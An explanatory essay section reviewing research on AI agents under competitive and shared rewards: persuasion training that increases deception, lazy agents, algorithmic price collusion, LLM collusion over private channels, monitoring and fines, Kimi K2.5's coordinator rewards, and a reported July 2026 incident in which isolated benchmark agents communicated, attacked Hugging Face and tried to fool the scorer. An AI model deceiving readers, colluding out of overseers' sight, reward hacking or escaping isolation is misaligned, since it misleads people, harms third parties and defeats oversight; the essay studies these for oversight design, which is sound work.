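Training that rewards a language model for beating a rival can reinforce whatever persuades the judge. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated readers chose between competing texts, and training reinforced the ones they preferred. The table shows the main results.

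| Setting | Gain in success | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Deception rose even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The models misled the readers rather than harming their rivals as saboteurs do in tournament theory. This is closer to agents polishing their reports to impress an overseer, but the models also made false claims.

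The 188.6% increase in disinformation must be relative, so it doesn't show how common disinformation was. The readers were language models, and people might have been harder or easier to fool. The results also don't isolate the effect of competition, because they compare trained models with the same models before training, and a model trained to please readers without any rival might learn to exaggerate too.

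Shared rewards can cause a different failure, in which one agent leaves nearly all the work to another. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines teams in which one language model plans and checks progress while another carries out the steps. Training rewards both for a correct final answer. In many conversations, one agent became what Zhang and colleagues call a "lazy agent". They measured laziness by how little the next step changed when they removed an agent's contribution.

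This behaviour resembles free-riding, although the agents faced no penalty for effort. Zhang and colleagues found a cause in the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 when the agents reach a correct answer in two turns, but only 1/10 when they take ten. Training therefore favours short conversations in which the agents barely consult each other.

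To reduce laziness, they corrected this bias and added a reward for influencing the next step. They also let the reasoning agent discard earlier steps and start again, because mistakes can build up in a longer conversation. A larger shared bonus would not have helped, because when an update divides rewards by the group's spread, as in Code-A1, doubling every reward leaves the update unchanged.

### Keeping the same competitor

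In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) separately varied whether agents met repeatedly and whether they could see one another's actions, the two conditions that make collusion easier in theory.

In a simulated market, two firms chose among 33 prices in each round. Each firm's price was set by an agent using tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation and updates it as profits come in. Each agent also had a small language model, but the researchers gave the table so much weight that the language model never changed the agent's preferred price.

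Each run had four agents and lasted 8,000 rounds. In half of the runs, every agent kept the same competitor throughout, and in the other half, the agents changed competitors at random about every 50 rounds. The researchers also varied whether agents could see their competitor's past prices and whether they could send short messages. They did five runs of each combination, for a total of 40.

The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive equilibrium and 1 is what a single owner of both firms would earn. Setting prices at random gives 0.38. They registered four tests before the main runs, which guards against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

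| Registered test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does keeping the same competitor raise profits? | Yes, by 0.27 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35) |
| Does it make agents punish price cuts more? | Inconclusive |
| Do profits fall when trained agents face a competitor they did not train with? | Yes, by 0.18 |
| Does hiding past prices from trained agents weaken punishment? | No detectable effect |

The profit result is strong because the difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. The punishment test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about, so it doesn't show that punishment was absent. The test with new competitors can't show that agents had adapted to one particular partner, because an agent may do worse against any new competitor.

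The other findings come from analyses and follow-up experiments outside the registered plan. Perhaps the most important concerns agents that couldn't see their competitor's prices. Their profits averaged 0.53 if they kept the same competitor and 0.23 if they didn't, though both groups started at 0.39. By the end of training, the gap between the groups was 0.52. When agents could see prices, the final gap was 0.15 and its interval included zero, so much of the effect there may have been a difference in how quickly prices rose.

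Threats can't explain the higher profits when prices were hidden, because an agent can't punish a price cut it can't see. Most of these outcomes weren't equilibria. For agents with a lasting competitor, a sizeable price cut would have raised profits immediately and without any response in 80% of the cases the researchers checked.

Arslan and colleagues suggest that the two learners' value estimates drift upwards together. If one agent happens to try a high price and both earn well, each raises its estimate of the value of whatever it was doing at the time. Neither agent needs to understand the other or intend to cooperate. To test this explanation, they made predictions before running further experiments or analyses, but only about half came out in the expected direction. Another explanation also fits many of the results. An agent that meets several competitors may learn to respond to their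 average behaviour, which is more competitive.

The follow-up experiments also help to show what it is about a lasting competitor that matters:

- A plain Q-learner with no language model attached showed the same effect in 25 further sets of runs, with an average difference of 0.31.
- With only two agents in the market, changing partners is impossible, and the difference disappeared.
- One permanent competitor raised profits by 0.23 compared with constant reshuffling. About three permanent competitors raised them by 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

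Having only one competitor seems to matter more for collusion than how long a pairing lasts. An overseer who decides which agents meet might be able to limit collusion by rotating each agent among several competitors, though Arslan and colleagues did not measure the downsides of doing so.

Arslan and colleagues also improved on the usual test for collusion, in which researchers force one agent to cut its price and watch whether the other retaliates. The other agent may cut its price only because that is the best response to a cheaper rival. They calculated how an agent with no interest in punishment would respond, and found that this accounted for a third to a half of the apparent retaliation in most of the visible-price conditions. An overseer who looked only for retaliation could therefore mistake ordinary competition for collusion, and would miss the high prices that arose without retaliation.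 Checking whether an agent is passing up profitable price cuts would catch most of those.

All this evidence concerns learning tables. When the researchers trained the small language model without the table, profits stayed near the competitive level, and keeping the same competitor had no clear effect.

In another exploratory experiment, they prompted larger language models to set prices without training them. The models saw their own recent history but not their competitor's price. Compared with changing competitors every round, keeping the same competitor raised profits by 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.55 for Qwen2.5 14B. A repeat with the 7B model gave an increase of 0.44.

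However, the models with a lasting competitor earned only slightly more than random prices would have. Most of the difference came from the reshuffled models charging very little, partly because their history mixed several competitors. When the 7B model's history included only past rounds with its current competitor, the gap fell to 0.23. Two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, charged high prices in both conditions and showed no effect. With the competitor's price visible, the 7B model's gap was 0.22 in ten planned sets of runs and 0.01 in ten more. The effect on prompted models therefore depends on the model and on what its prompt contains.

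### Fines for dividing a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared ways of stopping pairs of language models from dividing a market. They told the models to maximise their firm's long-run profit, which gave the models a reason to avoid fines.

The two firms each decide how much to make of two products. In the earlier study that the experiment builds on, the price of each product was

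$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2},$$

where $Q$ is the total amount both firms sell. Suppose each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the firms have opposite strengths. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm sells about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round.

If each firm instead leaves one product to the other, each sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800, while customers pay more and get less. A firm could gain another 200 by selling 20 units of its rival's product, so this division is not an equilibrium in a single round, though the firms may sustain it over repeated rounds.

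The study compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no oversight. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could recover their good standing, and they received a notice of their status every round.

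Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs per condition. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No oversight | Written ban | Warnings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
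| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban did not reliably change the scores. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini even scored higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). All six pairings scored lowest in the monitored condition.

In the example above, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 takes 630, while dividing the market gains a firm only about 356, so division stops paying if the monitor fines the firm in at least 57% of rounds. The penalties did not work by threat alone, since the monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

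The experiment can't show that the fines caused the improvement, because the notices also included the instruction "Diversify across commodities" and updates on firms' progress towards good standing. The written ban mentioned specialisation too, but gave firms no feedback on their behaviour. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of repeated advice.

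The collusion score is also based on the same signs of specialisation and dominance that the monitor penalises. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. Neither firm specialises or dominates, so the score is 0, but the price is 70 and each firm earns 1,500, which is more than in the competitive equilibrium. The monitor might catch this case because it also checks for firms whose quantities stay too similar. The fines reduced profit as well, so the drop in total profit doesn't show whether customers benefited. The study also used only two firms at a time, and all three models are small or fast versions rather than the strongest available.

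### Private channels inside a team

Members of a team with a common goal may also form a smaller group that pursues its own interests. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in simulations of software teams, hospitals and meeting scheduling. In the software task, the agents discuss their plans on a shared channel, and then each chooses at most one job. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs it completes and falls with their cost and with duplicated work.

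In the main experiment, the researchers opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They neither told nor encouraged the pair to collude, and all agents' instructions stayed the same. They compared runs with and without the channel on the same ten problems for 19 language models.

To measure collusive actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. If the other agents each missed out on 3 points of reward and the pair each missed out on 1, the advantage is 2. To measure collusive talk, the researchers had another language model (GPT-5.4) read the messages and score them from 0 to 5.

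The private channel raised the average score for collusive talk by 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable effect on actions. Nakamura and colleagues also report that the advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models (58%), about what one would expect by chance if the channel made no difference.

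They ran 50 problems with one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and its advantage did rise significantly, by 2.18. They treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for its already high advantage in the main experiment.

Some of the increase in collusive talk may be ordinary teamwork. In one example from the private channel, an agent says which task it will take and suggests that its partner choose a different one so they don't duplicate work. On one of the three scoring scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that might be normal cooperation. The scores agreed reasonably well with human judgments on the simplest scale (a rank correlation of 0.67) and less well on the other two (0.37 and 0.42). The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. It would be useful to compare the private channel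 with an additional public one.

Instructions had a much clearer effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, the pair's advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. The score for collusive talk rose by at least 1, also for 15 of the 19. In a smaller test with the model Kimi-K2, this simple instruction gave the pair a larger advantage than prompts urging it to deceive and manipulate the others.

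The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Kimi-K2 agents sometimes planned to collude but then did not make the choices that would have helped them, even when they could choose first. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Some models instead gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. Across models, the measure based on messages and the measure based on results had no significant correlation, so an overseer who monitors only one of them may miss part of the problem.

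An agent's position also affected how much harm it could do. In the hospital task, one agent controls supplies that every department needs. When the researchers told a group that included this agent to damage the team, the team's loss rose from its normal range of roughly 0.04 to 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups of only department agents had fewer ways to interfere and generally did less damage. This supports closer monitoring of agents that control shared resources.

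Colluding agents could also mislead the rest of the team. In the scheduling task, the more agents repeated the same false claim that someone was unavailable, the more the others believed it, though the effect on the final schedule was smaller. In the software task, some attempts at persuasion backfired because the colluding agents all went for the same attractive job and got in each other's way.

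Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each reduced collusion significantly. The researchers had some advantages over real overseers, because they knew which agents might be colluding and could calculate how well the team should have done. Most teams consisted of copies of one model making a single round of decisions. The agents were told about their rewards but not trained on them, so the experiments don't show whether training a team on its joint score would make its members more or less likely to collude.

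## Evidence from workplaces, markets and deployed AI systems

Laboratory researchers can choose the rewards, but their tasks are artificial. In workplaces and markets the stakes are real, though researchers usually have to wait for someone else to change the rewards, and sometimes can't see them at all.

### Fruit pickers paid against the average

A British fruit farm is one of the closest human parallels to an overseer with many agents. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) used its personnel records in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*. The farm first paid pickers according to how much they picked relative to the group's average, then switched to piece rates, a fixed amount per kilo regardless of what others picked.

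Suppose ten pickers each pick 100 kilos and earn £50 under the first scheme. If one of them picks 110, the average rises to 101. That picker now earns £54.46 and the other nine earn £49.50 each, so the extra £4.46 comes out of their pay. The farm pays the group £500 however much they pick, so together the pickers earn no more by working harder.

The average picker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates. Selfishness alone doesn't easily explain such a large rise. In a simple model, let effort cost half its square, as before, and let the new piece rate equal what a kilo earned under the old scheme. In a large group, productivity then rises by a factor of

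$$\frac{1}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the weight a picker puts on a pound lost by a colleague, compared with a pound of their own. Selfish pickers have a $\pi$ of zero and don't speed up at all. A 50% rise corresponds to a $\pi$ of one third. The farm's real pay rates and the pickers' real costs may have differed from these assumptions, so this is an illustration, not an estimate.

Bandiera and colleagues attributed the difference to pickers holding back for one another's sake. Pickers held back more beside friends under relative pay, but who worked nearby made no difference under piece rates. Better weather or riper fruit might have raised productivity after the switch to piece rates, but neither would explain why friendships mattered only under relative pay.

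Bandiera and colleagues found that the pickers held back only when they could watch one another. Kindness alone doesn't explain this, because someone who just wanted friends to earn more would also have held back unseen. The pattern looks more like collusion in a repeated tournament, where each competitor eases off as long as the others visibly do the same.

The same could happen among AI agents if an overseer scores each one against the group's average, the agents are penalized in some way for effort, and they can see one another's work. The update in Code-A1 also subtracts a group average, but the attempts it compares are generated without access to one another and aren't penalized for effort, so the farm's results provide little evidence about that case.

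### More effort and more fouls

Sabotage at work is hard to measure because people hide it. In football, though, referees record much of it as fouls. To encourage attacking play, the Spanish league began in 1995 to award three points for a win instead of two, while a draw still earned one. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied the effects of this change in a 2005 paper.

When two teams are level late in a match, a team that attacks has a chance $p$ of turning the draw into a win and a chance $q$ of turning it into a defeat. Attacking gains $p - q$ points on average under the old rule and $2p - q$ under the new one, so it is now worthwhile as long as defeat is less than twice as likely as victory. But a team that is already ahead now loses two points instead of one if its rival equalises, so it has twice as much reason to stop the rival from scoring, whether by defending well or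 by fouling.

Fouls might have risen for some other reason, such as stricter refereeing. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta therefore looked at the same teams in a cup competition, where the incentives had not changed, and subtracted any change there from the change in the league. The new rule increased attacking effort, but it also increased sabotage substantially, and the two effects left the number of goals about the same. Teams that were ahead also used more defenders.

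Tournament theory predicts roughly this when an overseer widens the gap between winners' and losers' prizes and contestants can interfere with one another. The parallel therefore holds only for AI agents that can affect one another's work. A football referee also sees most of the sabotage, which an overseer of AI agents may not.

### Public bodies with several principals

Evidence on common agency comes mainly from government. Local officials run India's rural employment scheme, which promises households up to 100 days of paid work a year. The officials' areas don't always match electoral boundaries, so some officials answer to one state politician and others to several.

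Saad Gulzar and Benjamin Pasquale used this mismatch in a 2017 study of nearly half a million villages. They found that officials implemented the scheme substantially better where they answered to a single politician.

The boundaries weren't random, which makes it harder to establish a cause. An area that several politicians share may also be more remote, more populous or politically different. Gulzar and Pasquale therefore added a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a dividing line because they should be alike in most other respects. The results increased their confidence that the number of politicians was the cause.

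Even so, more than one mechanism could produce this result. If only half the villages that benefit from an official's work are in a politician's constituency, that politician gets only half the political benefit of pressing the official to work harder, and may leave it to the other politicians. The politicians might also give conflicting instructions or duplicate each other's checks. Gulzar and Pasquale favour the first explanation, that politicians motivate officials when they expect to benefit themselves.

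Cost is another measure of performance. In 2007 Rune Sørensen examined Norwegian refuse-collection companies, some of them owned by several municipalities, and found that those with dispersed ownership tended to be less efficient. Causation is harder to establish here because municipalities choose whether to share a company. Small, scattered municipalities have more reason to share, and would probably pay more to collect their refuse anyway. Adjusting for size and distance helps only to the extent that the data record them.

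Both studies' findings fit the common-agency formula, in which incentives weaken as the number of principals grows. But neither study tests the formula, because the politicians and municipalities don't each offer the agent a payment tied to output. They are more like a developer and a deployer who each assume the other is checking an AI system than like two teams with competing reward terms.

### Pricing software at German fuel stations

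Software that sets fuel prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that used it. Such information is rarely available in any industry, as Assad, Clark and colleagues note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022). In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the same team therefore inferred adoption from prices. They looked for structural breaks, or abrupt and lasting changes, in measures of pricing behaviour that should shift when a program takes over from a person. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread.

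A station might also have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, so the researchers relied on adoption by each brand's headquarters. A headquarters decision to adopt makes every station of that brand more likely to adopt and is unlikely to depend on conditions in one town. The method would give misleading results if brands had adopted the software because they expected margins to rise at their stations anyway.

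In a 2020 working paper, Assad reports the following effects on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs:

| Market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| Only one station | No increase |
| Any market with competitors | 9% higher for adopting stations |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change in the market's margin |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% higher in the market |

A 28% rise would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents. A later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

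Stations without competitors didn't gain from the software, though they should have if it only helped stations predict demand. This suggests that the software weakened competition.

But the researchers could see only the prices and not the programs, so they couldn't tell what the algorithms were rewarded for, or whether they learned from rewards at all. Each program might have learned to maximise its own station's profit and drifted towards high prices, as the simulated agents with a lasting competitor did. Or it might have followed a fixed rule of matching every price cut immediately, which leaves a rival nothing to gain by cutting. Managers might also have adjusted the programs after seeing the results. Any of these could explain why margins would rise only when both stations adopt algorithms. The study has no direct evidence that any company intended to restrict competition.

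How closely rival firms using pricing software resemble several agents under one overseer depends on who supplied the software. Harrington names one outside developer, a2i Systems, whose product many German fuel stations used. A developer that supplies two rivals could design both programs with their combined profit in mind, but nobody oversees both programs if the rivals buy from different developers. An overseer who trains its own agents is in a much better position than economists who study pricing software, because it wrote the reward rule and can keep the training records.

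### How laboratories train teams of agents

AI companies reveal little about how they reward agents that work together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found only one public industrial case in its sample, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that explicitly discloses training a coordinating agent by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also lets an agent hand work to sub-agents, but the survey doesn't count this as evidence that Anthropic trained the coordinator this way.

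Kimi K2.5's coordinator breaks a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. It can create up to 100 sub-agents, according to Kimi's announcement. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that the Kimi Team trained only the coordinator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from an intermediate stage of training. The coordinator learns from its own choices and treats the sub-agents' outputs as information from its environment.

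The team gives two reasons for this, credit assignment and unstable training. If every sub-agent were rewarded for the final answer, training would reinforce any bad work behind a correct answer and discourage any good work behind a wrong one. If all the agents changed at once, each would be learning from partners whose behaviour kept shifting.

Freezing the sub-agents also removes most of the strategic problem. With only one learner, there is no equilibrium among learners to select, and a frozen sub-agent can't learn to collude or leave its work to others. Training Winter's two coding agents in turn applies the same idea, because each learns with a fixed partner. But a frozen sub-agent can't learn to work better with the coordinator, and it keeps any bad behavior it learned in earlier training.

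The coordinator's incentives still needed care. Its reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}},$$

where $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating sub-agents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ for the share of subtasks they finish, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ for the quality of the final result. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the first two terms count.

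The table uses invented numbers for a coordinator that is still bad at delegating. The coordinator earns 0.2 for creating sub-agents and another 0.3 if they finish all their subtasks.

| What the coordinator does | Result only | With reward for creating sub-agents | With all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Delegates real subtasks, 90% finished | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
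| Creates sub-agents that finish nothing, and works alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hands out trivial subtasks, and works alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

If only the result is rewarded, the coordinator does best by working alone and never learns to delegate, a failure the Kimi Team calls "serial collapse". Rewarding it for creating sub-agents encourages it to create useless ones, which the team calls "spurious parallelism". With the reward for finished subtasks, real delegation earns more than creating useless sub-agents, but in this example trivial subtasks earn an even higher reward.

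Two other features of the training limit this last problem. The team gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that eventually only the result counts. By then the coordinator must have become good enough at delegating to prefer it. The team also limits the number of "critical steps", which measure how long the work takes when sub-agents run in parallel. Each stage counts the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

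$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big).$$

Suppose the coordinator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40. The stage counts as 41 steps. If the coordinator divides the same work into parts of 20, 21 and 21, the stage counts as 22. Creating trivial subtasks doesn't lower the count, because it doesn't shorten the longest part.

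On tasks that require searching many sources, the full system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results show that delegation can work. They don't show that freezing the sub-agents was better than training them, because the Kimi Team didn't compare the system with a team whose members all trained together.

OpenAI says it intends to keep agents isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation. In some training samples, however, a model can delegate work to other agents, and these agents can communicate. The description does not cover whether agents that interact share a reward.

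### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

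About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. However, an AI system assigned these motives, and the researchers had no time to check its work closely.

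Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are like this. Agents with these tasks could pass only by cheating, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them.

Each agent had its own task to pass. The investigators describe no shared score, and nobody has shown that the agents' rewards were linked. Their interests still overlapped because the same kind of scorer judged them all, so one agent's discovery could raise another's chance of passing. An overseer can unintentionally create an externality by judging many agents in the same way.

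The theory of teams would predict free-riding here. Suppose an agent would lose its own 10% chance of passing by running an experiment that raises the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. The others would gain two expected passes in total, but an agent that cares only about its own score should decline. On the message board, some agents accepted risks of this kind, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate free-riding. Some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, which would leave them little to lose by helping. Even then, a purely self-interested agent would have no reason to help.

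Past training is one possible explanation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain other settings, and the habit may have carried over. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on the same research model, so they probably shared its tendencies. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings don't show which of these explanations is right or rule out others.

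There is better evidence that training encouraged the cheating itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received positive rewards afterwards. One agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and earned a reward for completing the task. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats such reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation. Reward hacking needs only one agent and a scorer that accepts the wrong thing, so it would arise even if no agent's reward depended on another's.

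Wijk and colleagues had six days for the investigation and far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not set out to learn how OpenAI scores the training samples in which agents work together. Those scoring rules would show whether the agents had previously been rewarded for one another's success.
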